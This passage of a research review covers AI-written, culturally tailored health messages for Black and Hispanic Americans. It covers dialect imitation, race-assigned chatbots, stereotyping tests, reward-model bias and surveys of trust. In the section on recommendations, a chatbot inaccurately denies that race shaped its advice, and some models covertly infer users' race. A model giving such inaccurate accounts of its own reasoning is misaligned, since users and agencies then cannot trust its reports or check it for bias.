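| It sounds like something a Black American would say | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| It sounds like someone mocking AAE | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| It would offend me if a chatbot said it | −0.78 | −0.86 | −0.53 | −0.86 |

Raters scored the models' text at least as high for authenticity as the real speech, and generally didn't find it mocking or offensive. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant.

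The finding that software sounded more like Black Americans than real Black speakers did is a little suspicious, though. Real speakers don't use dialect in every sentence, and a model told to write in African American English (AAE) may use more of it than a person would. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) checked 100 excerpts from similar interviews for five grammatical features of AAE and found none in 37 of them. The transcripts also included notes about things like laughter, which may have made the real speech look less natural on the page.

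The good results also depended on prompts that included examples of real AAE. Without them, the models sometimes refused, didn't follow the instructions or wrote something that didn't fit the conversation. Even with examples, Llama 3 did badly at continuing tweets. Raters leaned slightly towards calling its continuations mocking (0.14) but disagreed that the real tweets were (−0.79).

A model with good average ratings can also produce some terrible messages. One rater strongly agreed that a Mixtral continuation that spelled "was" as "wuz" and "to" as "tuh" sounded like mockery. Most Americans pronounce "was" that way in ordinary speech, so the spelling doesn't indicate the speaker's dialect and mostly makes her look uneducated. An agency sending thousands of messages would need to catch cases like this.

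In a separate survey, Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans when they would want AI to use AAE. The scenarios included assistants for work and personal tasks, a customer-service bot, an educational avatar, and software that finishes the user's own emails or texts. Respondents mostly wanted either SAE or a setting that let them switch dialects. They favoured SAE for emails but were more open to software that automatically matched their dialect in texts. Employers and schools have often penalised people for using AAE, so many Black Americans have learned to be careful about when they use it.

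The researchers conclude that people want AI to be able to produce African American English. That seems right, but people may want the option without wanting to use it often, since an optional setting doesn't affect those who never turn it on.

### Why both results can be true

The raters judged whether text sounded like a Black American, while people in the video experiment knew that a machine was addressing them and had to decide whether to take its advice. Even perfect African American English (AAE) might not persuade them if they object to the speaker. Similarly, a White doctor who suddenly switched to flawless AAE with a Black patient would probably not win her trust.

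The tasks also differed, since the interview passages were about people's lives, where AAE would be natural, and the video task was a factual quiz. The survey suggests that Black Americans prefer SAE when they want a machine to get something done, so the quiz result is less surprising than the researchers' predictions made it seem. A message about a screening test could resemble either task, because it gives formal medical advice but an agency may want it to sound like a conversation with a friend.

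To separate the two explanations, researchers could give everyone the same AAE message and tell half that a Black health worker wrote it and half that AI did. If the message did badly only with the AI label, the problem would be who readers thought wrote it. If it did badly with both labels, AAE would probably be wrong for that kind of message.

### Writing AAE and speaking it

AAE is mainly a spoken variety, and it seems to work better in a chatbot's speech than in its text. For *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite one side of 100 prepared dialogues in light, medium or heavy AAE. AAE speakers then rated the results on qualities such as warmth and trustworthiness. The written AAE chatbots often did worse than the SAE version, and De Timmerman and colleagues report that ratings fell as the amount of AAE rose. But when the chatbots spoke, evaluators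 preferred an African American voice with subtle AAE.

One likely reason is that a voice can have an accent without any strange spelling. In writing, the models relied heavily on respelling words to suggest pronunciation, and the heaviest versions averaged more than three respellings per turn. If this is the reason, people might respond well to a recorded reminder in a Black speaker's voice even though the same words, respelled to show the accent, would look like a caricature.

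This is also the closest any of these dialect experiments came to health communication. Twenty of the 100 dialogues were about health care, with the chatbot in a role such as a doctor. The evaluators judged finished conversations between other speakers, so they weren't getting advice about their own health. None of the experiments tested a message from a health agency or recorded whether anyone acted on medical advice. Someone deciding whether to believe a warning about cancer may care more about professionalism, or more about warmth, than someone guessing the colour of a watch, but it is unclear which.

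### What people object to

Interviews better explain why imitation can annoy people, but they don't show how many it annoys. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans who already used AI writing tools. Each participant wrote gossip as if texting a best friend, and the researchers then asked ChatGPT to continue the story in the same tone and vernacular.

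One woman gave ChatGPT's output an "A for effort", although it didn't sound like her. Another compared it to Black characters in "old 70's movies" and called it "almost disrespectful". She said ChatGPT was making a lot of assumptions about her. She also felt that the language belonged to her community and that she couldn't identify with a machine that used it.

This is partly an objection about consent. She had written in her own dialect for a friend, and the software used it too, without being invited to. A health chatbot would have even less justification for using AAE if its only reason was that a patient's file listed her as Black. In the video experiment, one participant particularly disliked the idea of AI using AAE if the person programming it "isn't Black". Putting Black people in charge of the design might address that complaint, but better imitation would not.

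Other interviewees wanted AI to use AAE. One said it would make the tools more inclusive, and another wanted them to mimic African American conversations more. The woman who disliked ChatGPT's story still thought AI should perhaps be able to reply in AAE, as long as it avoided stereotypes.

The participants' more basic complaint was that software didn't understand them. Autocorrect kept changing their words, and one woman concluded that "it wasn't built for us". A chatbot could address this complaint by understanding questions in AAE and replying in plain SAE. Understanding AAE may also be technically easier than producing it. The model that De Timmerman and colleagues found best at detecting AAE features also used the fewest of them when continuing a conversation.

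The interviews are limited because the lead researcher recruited people partly through his own social media and group chats, and most participants had university degrees. Participants were also reacting to an older version of ChatGPT. A newer model might produce better AAE, which would help with the complaint about old films but not with the complaint about who owns the language.

### Companions with a race

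Some AI products go further and claim a racial identity. In 2023 Meta introduced an AI profile called Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two" who talked about her mother's fried chicken and collard greens. Meta removed the profile after a public backlash in 2025. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and reports interviews with 12 people who used AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. Five were Black (one of them also White), five were Asian, one was White and one was Hispanic.

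Participants chose a race and gender for a new AI companion and talked to two versions of it without knowing how they differed. The researchers had told one version to act out its race and mention it naturally, and had told the other that it had no race and shouldn't imply one. The vast majority of participants preferred the version without a race, and only one preferred the other. One person called the references to race "forced".

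Some people thought the version with no race played the race they had chosen better. They seem to have supplied the identity themselves. This suggests that designers may need far fewer cultural signals than they think, since users who already picture the companion a certain way will read that identity into ordinary replies.

With only 12 participants, this finding is tentative, and the conversations were unusual. Participants opened them with questions adapted from tests of aggression and submissiveness, such as whether the companion would use violence to protect its rights. A companion that brought up race in reply could easily sound forced. The same companion might have seemed more natural in an ordinary chat about family or food.

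Not everyone wanted the companions to be neutral, either. Some liked the idea of a companion that shared their background, and one participant wanted subtle cultural references and found the neutral version lacking. Others thought race should have little or no effect on a companion's replies.

Participants also raised two concerns that apply directly to health agencies. One feared that AI could infer a user's race from personal data and tailor its answers to it. Another said that giving AI a race in order to gain trust amounts to "biasing people to trust you". The second objection also poses a problem for cultural tailoring in general, which often aims to build trust. It is strongest when the identity is invented, which is always the case with a chatbot.

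### A Black face on a hiring avatar

An avatar can appear Black or White without using any dialect. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), 215 Black and White people in Britain, Germany and the United States had a practice job interview with a realistic AI avatar. The avatar's apparent race and gender varied, but its voice settings and questions stayed the same. It then rejected everyone with the same message.

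Before the rejection, participants (Black and White combined) rated the Black avatars higher on cognitive trust, which covers qualities such as reliability. The averages out of 7 were 5.64 for the Black avatars and 5.28 for the White avatars, a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. Shared identity doesn't explain this result, because whether the avatar matched the participant's own race made no detectable difference to trust. The experiment used only two Black and two White avatars, so one particularly trustworthy face could have produced much of the gap.

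Racial matching mattered more when the avatar rejected people. Those rejected by an avatar of another race were more likely to think that their ethnicity had affected how it treated them, with an average rating of 2.19 out of 5 compared with 1.82 for matched avatars. Both averages are low, so most people weren't accusing the avatar of racism. Still, a health agency that tests its avatar only on friendly reminders could miss a problem that might appear when the avatar tells a patient she doesn't qualify for a free test.

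### Knowing the culture without copying the speech

Black technologists built ChatBlackGPT for Black users and launched it in June 2024. It offers cultural knowledge rather than imitating African American English (AAE). In *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants*, Egede, Al Haque and colleagues (2025) gave ChatBlackGPT and ChatGPT 271 questions about travel and culture in the Black diaspora. They used software to measure the answers' tone and reading level, and closely read the answers to four questions.

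ChatGPT and ChatBlackGPT gave similar basic advice in a positive or neutral tone, but ChatBlackGPT added history, named specific books and places, and dealt directly with safety. When a question mentioned being a Black woman, ChatGPT's answer could leave out both "Black" and "woman" and suggest engaging with "the locals", which is not very helpful to someone worried about racism on a trip.

Changing the advice itself to fit the user's social conditions resembles deep tailoring. It also avoids many of the problems with imitating dialect, because a chatbot can explain why a Black traveller might be wary of a town without pretending to have grown up there. A health chatbot could similarly explain a patient's reasons for avoiding hospitals without claiming to share them.

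No users took part in the comparison, so it doesn't show that Black users trust ChatBlackGPT more. ChatBlackGPT's answers were also harder to read, mostly at college level, while ChatGPT's were mostly at early high school level. Text that hard to read would be a serious drawback in a health leaflet. The comparison also can't show whether Black authorship alone would earn trust. Researchers could test that by giving people identical answers but telling them different things about who built the assistant.

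### Spanish is a different problem

A patient who reads only Spanish needs a Spanish message to understand the information. Most AAE speakers can already read SAE, so putting a message into AAE changes how it sounds much more than who can understand it. Results about AAE are therefore not a reason to avoid offering Spanish. They are more relevant to messages that imitate Hispanic speech for people who would have been happy with English, such as an English reminder with a few Spanish endearments added.

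An agency can learn very little from the studies in this section about how Hispanic people would react to AI that adopts their dialect or identity. The dialect experiments recruited Black Americans or AAE speakers, and the hiring experiment analysed only Black and White participants. The companion interviews included one Hispanic woman, who liked her companion to share her appearance because it felt like talking to someone who related to her. This is one person's view, and it concerns the companion's looks rather than its language.

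Many bilingual people mix languages in conversation. Finch and colleagues summarise research, much of it on English with Spanish or Hindi, in which chatbots that could do the same showed more empathy and built better rapport with bilingual users. They also describe the wider research on chatbots that resemble their users linguistically as inconsistent. This evidence is indirect, because rapport with a chatbot is very different from trust in a health department.

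Translating into Spanish also requires choices that English doesn't. Spanish has a formal and an informal word for "you", *usted* and *tú*, and a model told to sound friendly may use *tú* with a 75-year-old who expects *usted*. Vocabulary also varies by region. Many Puerto Ricans call a bus a *guagua*, which means "baby" in Chile. Plain, widely understood Spanish would avoid most of these problems without the new ones that guessing at someone's regional speech could create.

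An agency that asks a model to play a Hispanic character so that it sounds familiar might also get a stereotype. Wang and colleagues had three language models answer personality questionnaires as people of different races. One model scored about 25 points higher for aggression when playing Hispanic men than when playing White men, on a scale from 29 to 145. A second scored about 9 points higher, and the third showed no reliable difference. The instructions specified race, gender, age and income, but not temperament. The study tested questionnaire answers rather than health messages.

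An agency can avoid much of the guesswork about Spanish by asking "English, Spanish or both?" on a clinic form, which won't offend many people. Asking a patient whether she wants her screening reminder in African American English would be much stranger. A chatbot could instead start in plain Standard American English, understand whatever she writes, and let her decide whether to change the style.

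## Tests of what language models write when asked to tailor

A chatbot that writes in plain Standard American English can still base a message on wrong assumptions about the reader. Readers may not notice, because each sees only one message and can't compare it with what the chatbot would have written for someone of another race. Researchers can make that comparison by sending a model thousands of nearly identical requests and measuring how its answers change.

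### How a model tailors a message

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, based on the prompt and on patterns it learned from a large collection of writing. Adding "Black woman, 58" to a prompt makes the model more likely to use words that appeared near similar phrases in that collection. If people writing about Black women's health often mentioned church and family, the message will probably mention them too, even if the patient has told her clinic that religion isn't important to her.

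Surface tailoring is easier for a model because names, foods and greetings are common in writing about any group, and the model can add them to a message without changing its argument. The reasons people in one neighbourhood avoid one clinic may not appear in the training data, so deep tailoring requires someone to supply them, for example from interviews with residents. The model also needs current facts about local services, which the Florida hurricane chatbots lacked, and the patient's own answers about what matters to her.

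A model may infer a user's race even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran 14,000 scripted conversations with three small open models. In some, the user never mentioned race but asked about foods, drinks and hobbies associated with one group. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to detect which group the model had assigned to the user. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe detected "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with Google's Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics.

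The models almost never revealed these guesses when the user asked about them directly. But when a user who had discussed such topics asked Llama 3.1 for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Stating an identity usually helped, but when White users talked about foods or hobbies associated with another race, the probe on Gemma detected that race more often than the one they had stated. All three models are very small by current standards, and the guesses affected their internal states more than their written answers.

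### Stereotype or personalisation?

A chatbot's guess about a user's race can also be useful to that user. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven chatbots, asking for universities in the United States or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others hinted at it through dialect or details such as volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. A third set stated it, for example with "keep in mind, I am Black." The researchers used government statistics to calculate what share of the people at each recommended university or in each recommended neighbourhood were of the user's race.

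Stating a race changed the chatbots' recommendations a great deal, except for White users. Mentioning organisations or activities associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect alone had very little. The chatbots might recommend historically Black universities to a student who said she was Black, which many Black students would welcome. They might also recommend them to a student who only mentioned her volunteering, though she hadn't asked for that and may not be Black.

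Answers that ignore race are also biased toward White users. These users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, so the chatbots' default answers suited them best. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to get equally suitable answers.

Even when users invited personalisation, the chatbots personalised their answers only narrowly. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities, while those Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained more than half. The chatbots' explanations also contained stereotypes. When only the dialect differed, they emphasised lenient admissions more for Hispanic students and part-time work more for Black students.

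The chatbots' explanations of their own choices were also unreliable. When prompts gave no identity, GPT-4o recommended neighbourhoods that were 12.5% Black on average. When Black users asked afterwards whether race had influenced its recommendations, the average was 35.6% in cases where it answered yes, and still 15.9% where it answered no. An agency therefore can't check a message for stereotypes by asking the model whether it used any. A better check is to generate the same message for several races and compare the results.

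These chatbots date from 2024, and the researchers warn that later ones may behave differently. Their distinction still applies to health messages, since a clinic that inserts a patient's race into a prompt is requesting personalisation the patient didn't ask for. A targeted message can make people feel judged.

### Norms that patients only imply

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can detect values that patients often show without naming. The researchers used health profiles of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese) from Mosaica, a database that experts compiled through months of interviews and work with the communities. From each profile they listed values, such as respect for authority, and norms that follow from those values, such as hesitating to ask a doctor questions.

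They then invented ten people for each culture and randomly chose which values each person held. Someone who holds most of the values behind a norm follows it, someone who rejects most of them avoids it, and someone who is evenly split is neutral. A model will therefore do badly if it treats every Afghan patient as following every Afghan norm.

Each invented person had 18 earlier conversations with a chatbot, three of them about health. The researchers removed direct statements of nationality but kept hints such as greetings or a mention of halal food. The models then answered 52 real questions from health forums for each of the 60 people, for a total of 3,120 cases. GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist of ways to accommodate each person's norms and graded the answers against it. The table shows the percentage of norms that the answers accommodated.

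| Model | Norms the person follows: question only | With past conversations | With norms stated | Norms the person avoids: question only | With past conversations | With norms stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 23.7 | 38.2 | 46.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 90B | 1.8 | 2.6 | 14.5 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 25.5 |
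| Qwen 3.5 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 28.6 | 43.7 | 0.9 |

(Qwen often produced no final answer when it had extra context, which probably explains its last scores.)

The models score much higher with people who avoid their culture's norms, mostly because a standard Western answer already suits those people. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% for these norms before it knew anything about the person. Reading 18 conversations raised its score by only 4.4 points for norms people avoid and 3 points for norms they follow. Telling it to work through the cultural cues step by step further raised its score for norms people follow, from 6.5% to 10.3%.

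Stating the norms outright helped far more. It more than tripled GPT-5.2's score for norms people follow, though the model still missed more than three-quarters of them. The improvement is good evidence for asking patients about their values instead of relying on a model to infer them.

The low scores probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.2 had rated as relevant to more than 90% of the norms, which seems implausible for a question about a rash. A good answer to that question might reasonably leave out who makes decisions in the family, but it would lose marks for doing so. GPT-5.2 also graded its own answers. In a check of 50 responses, its grades matched those of two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. Comparing one model's scores with and without the norms is safer than taking any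 single score literally. The test also included no Black American or Hispanic profiles, and scores varied too much between cultures for the other profiles' results to stand in for them.

### What reward models prefer

Some of a chatbot's habits come from a later stage of training. Developers collect pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers written in a dialect, the chatbot may learn to avoid that dialect.

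Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 openly available reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers in Standard American English. They repeated the test after software rewrote the questions and answers in African American English (AAE), which the paper calls African American Language. On average, the models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

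One of the mistakes involved a user who asked for help interpreting blood test results. When the two possible answers were in Standard American English, one reward model correctly scored the cautious answer higher, which recommended a health professional. When the same two answers were in African American English, the model gave the higher score to the one that cheerfully agreed to interpret the results.

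When the question was in AAE, all 17 models also scored an SAE reply higher than an AAE one, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Many users may not mind this, since Black Americans in the experiments on dialect often preferred SAE from a machine, but less accurate scoring of which answer is safe or helpful is harder to justify.

Using software to write the AAE texts weakens the evidence that reward models penalize AAE itself. AAE speakers had rated the output of one of the two rewriting tools only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have given lower scores because the text was awkward. The researchers also tested 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Nine models scored AAE higher, six scored SAE higher and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly tweets with no question attached, an unusual input for a reward model, so this test isn't decisive either. Neither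 test examined chatbots trained with these reward models.

Reward models may affect tone as well as dialect. Hussain and colleagues found that GPT-4's road-safety messages were more positive than the human-written ones, and they suggest training with reward models as one possible reason.

### What readers flag

Tabaczynski, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written messages with real people instead of the invented ones used in benchmarks. In their University of Michigan study, *Acceptability of Generative AI-authored Messages for Promoting Physical Activity*, 630 adults aged 40 or over each read 80 text messages about exercise and marked any that seemed culturally insensitive or had other problems. They flagged messages for cultural insensitivity in 4.9% of 49,859 ratings, or about four messages per person, and for quality in 6.1% of 49,894. ChatGPT wrote the messages, and the participants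 came from the survey platform Prolific, according to the University of Michigan's *Optimizing prompts for text messages to evoke urges for physical activity*.

The researchers told half the participants in advance that AI had written the messages. Those participants flagged more messages as culturally insensitive than the other half, who read the same text. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also flagged more. Tabaczynski suggests in the University of Michigan's *A pocket-sized personal trainer* that people who like AI may also know more about its biases. The survey also asked people to look for insensitivity, and mentioning AI could have made them look harder.

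Neither the study's abstract nor the university's account gives results by race, and an overall average can hide a serious problem. Suppose one in ten participants was Black, and 30% of them found a message insulting while nobody else did. Only 3% of all participants would flag it, so it would look better than the average message.

The messages were also written for middle-aged and older adults in general, not for any ethnic group. The low rate of flags shows that ordinary AI-written encouragement seldom offends people, but it is little evidence of how people would react to messages in which the model has tried to sound Black or Hispanic, which are much more likely to contain stereotypes.

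Most complaints about quality concerned relevance. One message suggested dancing, and a participant replied, "I don't dance." Another told people to stand while drinking their morning coffee, which doesn't help people who don't drink coffee. Suggesting dancing instead of the gym is also a standard example of cultural tailoring, so a suggestion that suits a group can still be irrelevant to someone in it.

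### Local references in Kenya and Nigeria

*AI-Driven Health Messaging and Epistemic Justice in the Global South*, by Addie and McNealy, compared 120 health messages from Kenya and Nigeria about vaccine hesitancy or maternal health. The AI-written messages were adapted to sound local, though often in a shallow way. Of the two AI systems studied, the World Health Organization's SARAH was medically precise but repetitive, while ChatGPT told livelier stories, some of which didn't fit the culture.

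The researchers wrote for Gavi that the AI messages' shallow cultural references included farming metaphors that might work in a village but put off readers in a city. One would expect this from a model given only a country's name. Some of the AI-generated images also had distorted faces.

The human-written campaigns were more accurate than the AI-written ones, but they weren't deeply tailored. They relied on medical authority and made little use of what communities already knew. Nearly all the messages, whoever wrote them, treated people as passive recipients of expert advice. The researchers concluded that neither approach was better overall.

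Raters sometimes score AI's cultural adaptations higher than an expert's. In *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, raters scored AI's and a psychologist's adaptations of two therapy techniques. In the first set of ratings, the AI versions of both techniques averaged higher for cultural relevance (18.2 against 16.0 and 18.8 against 16.8). In the second set, AI led on one technique and the psychologist on the other. A high relevance rating doesn't show that a cultural reference is correct, so it can't replace a check by someone who knows the culture.

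### Accuracy in Spanish

Good cultural content doesn't help if the medical facts are wrong. For years, researchers found that models did worse on medical questions in languages other than English. The best recent models do nearly as well in Spanish as in English, at least on exams.

*HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on the same medical questions in nine languages, after two bilingual medical experts had checked each translation. The table shows average accuracy on its 300 multiple-choice questions for five of the models.

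| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 88% |
| MedGemma 27B | 80% | 71% |
| MediPhi | 60% | 50% |

The differences for the top three models amount to a handful of questions and could easily be due to chance. MedGemma and MediPhi, smaller models built for medicine, scored about ten points lower in Spanish. An agency that picks a model because it was built for medicine could serve its Spanish-speaking patients worse.

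Results from mostly older models are less encouraging. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models and found that, on questions first written in English, accuracy was significantly lower in most languages than in English. The differences between widely used languages were smaller on questions first written in Spanish, so translation may account for some of English's apparent lead.

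Newer models that reason at length before answering may also be less sensitive to the language of a prompt. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), prompt language affected the overall quality of diagnoses from every model except OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model.

The kind of health claim affected accuracy at least as much as the language did for the seven models tested in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025). The models judged 1,975 officially approved nutrition and health claims in 21 languages. Their accuracy was about 97% in English and similarly high in related European languages, but all of these claims were true, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. The models were wrong between 28% and 44% of the time on 9,088 English-language claims from news,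 government and scientific sources, which included both true and false claims.

An agency often needs only a translation of text that its staff have already checked, and models do this well. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude Sonnet translate 100 sets of instructions, and Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged the translations accurate. In *Advancing health equity*, a 2025 study of answers to 27 common questions about kidney donation, Spanish-speaking kidney specialists gave GPT-4's translations an average of 5 out of 5 for linguistic accuracy and 4.89 for cultural sensitivity. Patients might have judged the cultural fit differently.

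*Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions* found that six popular chatbots gave good-quality answers in Spanish but were poor at telling people which steps to take. Earlier research found the same weakness in English, so better Spanish alone won't fix it. For a screening reminder, the clinic has to supply the phone number and date.

### What newer models fix and what reviewers catch

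Spanish accuracy is the clearest improvement. Progress on stereotypes is harder to judge, because the tests of hidden guesses and biased recommendations used models from 2024 or early 2025. One hopeful result comes from HealMed, where an AI grader found biased or demographically unsuitable advice in fewer than 3% of open-ended answers in every language group. But those were general medical questions, and the models weren't asked to tailor their answers. CCBench tested much newer models, which still missed most of the norms that people only implied.

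Different reviewers catch different faults. Bilingual medical experts can correct terminology, although in HealMed they had to change only 1% of the words in the Spanish machine translations. The Michigan team went through about 18 rounds of internal review, revising prompts and checking that the messages were varied, appropriate and based on evidence. The low rate of flags therefore comes from text that people had worked on for some time, and an agency that sends out a model's first attempt shouldn't expect a rate that low.

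Community reviewers can spot problems that a medical expert would miss, such as a farming metaphor in a message for city readers. They could also tell a clinic that its reminder sounds false or condescending. The study comparing the Kenyan and Nigerian messages recommends including local health workers, traditional leaders and other community members in these reviews.

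## Surveys of trust in AI health information and records of its use

Many Black and Hispanic Americans already get health information from AI, mostly by asking a chatbot. National surveys suggest they do this at least as often as White Americans. It is much less clear whether they trust the answers.

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether they ever used chatbots for any of eight reasons, such as working out what was causing their symptoms or getting health information cheaply, and 34% said they did. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February separate questions about medical advice and emotional support. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked 1,343 adults in February and March whether they had used AI for health information or advice in the past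 year.

| Survey | Use of AI | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | Ever, for at least one of eight health reasons | 29% | 35% | 39% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Ever, for medical advice | 18% | 21% | 23% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Ever, for emotional support or advice | 7% | 15% | 13% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | In the past year, for mental health | 12% | 21% | 19% |

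The racial gap in AI use is most convincing for mental health, because two organisations asked different questions and both found that Black adults were roughly twice as likely as White adults to use AI for it. The gap for other health questions is smaller and may not exist. KFF found no racial difference in use for physical health, and Pew warns that some of the differences in its February survey are not statistically significant. But Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, an October 2025 survey of 5,111 adults, found that Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than White adults to get health information from chatbots at least sometimes. Age and insurance probably explain part of these differences, since young and uninsured people use AI more for mental health, and KFF points out that Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured.

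The share of Americans who report using AI for health depends heavily on how the question is worded. In Pew's October survey, 22% got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. In KFF's first 2026 poll, 32% had used AI for health in the past year. In May, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults how often, if at all, they used AI tools to find health information, and about 60% said at least occasionally. Actual use can't have nearly doubled in three months. Some people who had tried a chatbot only once or twice probably chose "occasionally" but wouldn't otherwise have counted themselves as users.

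KFF asked the same question in June 2024 and May 2026, which measures growth better than comparing answers to different questions. The share of adults who used AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% to 29%, and the share who never did fell from 63% to 41%, according to KFF's full results. Hispanic adults were more likely than White adults to use it at least monthly.

These polls are a poor guide to the views of Hispanic people who need information in Spanish, the group for whom an AI translation would matter most. KFF's May poll included 420 Hispanic adults, but only 73 interviews were in Spanish. That is too few to show whether Spanish speakers trust AI more or less than Hispanic people who prefer English.

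### Use without much trust

In KFF's first poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who hadn't. Overall, about a third of the public trusted it that much.

This split helps explain how use can grow quickly while most people stay distrustful. If another 10% of adults started using AI for health and came to trust it at the same rate as current users, overall trust would rise by only about five points. The actual rise may be smaller, since some current users probably tried AI because they already trusted it, and people who haven't tried it may be harder to persuade.

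People may also use a source they don't fully trust because it is quick or convenient. Among the users KFF surveyed, 65% gave wanting quick information as a major reason, while 18% gave the belief that AI was as reliable as a health care provider. In October, Pew found that 48% of people who got health information from chatbots called it highly convenient and 18% called it highly accurate. Among people who got information from health care providers, 65% called it highly accurate.

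People who ask a chatbot for health advice do not necessarily follow it. KFF found that 58% of people who used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Some were probably checking the chatbot's answer, and others may have been following its advice to see someone. These polls therefore measure use, which is weaker evidence of trust than acting on the advice.

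Trust can fall while use rises. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) reports that in a national poll by Ohio State's medical centre, the share of people open to AI being part of their care dropped from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. One possible explanation is that people would rather choose to ask a chatbot than have a clinic choose AI for them. Patients don't ask for AI-written reminders, so the growing popularity of health chatbots is weak evidence that they would welcome one.

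#### Trust among Black and Hispanic adults

KFF's 2026 trust figures compare users with non-users, not racial groups. In an earlier KFF poll, Black and Hispanic adults were somewhat more likely than White adults to be confident that chatbots' health information is accurate, although about half or more of each group were not confident.

Broader attitudes to AI look similar. In Pew's February survey, 33% of White adults expected AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years, compared with 26% of both Black and Hispanic adults. But Black and Hispanic adults weren't much more likely to expect a positive effect (about a fifth of each group did), and they were more likely to be unsure (27% and 24%, against 18% of White adults).

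This is some evidence against the idea that people with good reasons to distrust medicine will distrust AI even more, but it doesn't show that they trust AI. A single useful answer or insulting message might sway someone who is unsure about AI.

### When there is no doctor to ask

People with a good doctor will compare a chatbot with that doctor, but people without insurance may realistically have only a search engine, or nothing, to compare it with. Among KFF's users, 19% said a major reason they had turned to AI was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they didn't have a regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% gave cost as a major reason.

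Other surveys also link the use of AI for health information to cost and lack of insurance. The West Health-Gallup Center surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they hadn't wanted to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they couldn't pay for one, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). Pew found that uninsured people used chatbots for health more than insured people did, even after accounting for age, income and other factors.

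Lack of access is more common among Black and Hispanic people. When KFF asked in May why people used social media for health information, 29% of Hispanic users and 23% of Black users said a major reason was that they didn't have a regular provider or couldn't afford one, compared with 12% of White users. The question was about social media, but users overall cited this reason about as often as people cited cost and lack of a provider for using AI.

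Access to care may affect trust in AI as well as use of it. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports NORC's October 2025 finding that 6% of adults trusted AI more than their own health care provider and another 15% trusted it equally. A follow-up, NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, found slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. Perhaps they had used AI more and found it helpful, or they may have had lower standards or worse experiences with doctors. Only the first explanation would give a clinic reason to think that AI has earned their trust.

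Poor access to care explains only part of this use, however. Most users in KFF's survey didn't give cost or the lack of a provider as a major reason, and college graduates and people with high incomes were among the most likely to use chatbots for health in Pew's June survey. People with good access to care may still want help when their doctor is unavailable, such as an explanation of a test result on a weekend.

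### The NAACP's hope and fear

In November 2026 the NAACP, the largest civil rights organisation in the United States, published *AI Fluency is a Challenge on Both Sides of the Exam Room* with the drug company Sanofi. It argues that AI could widen the gap in care if Black communities can't access it or if the tools are biased, according to San Bernardino American News' *NAACP Warns AI Could Worsen Black Health Disparities* (2026).

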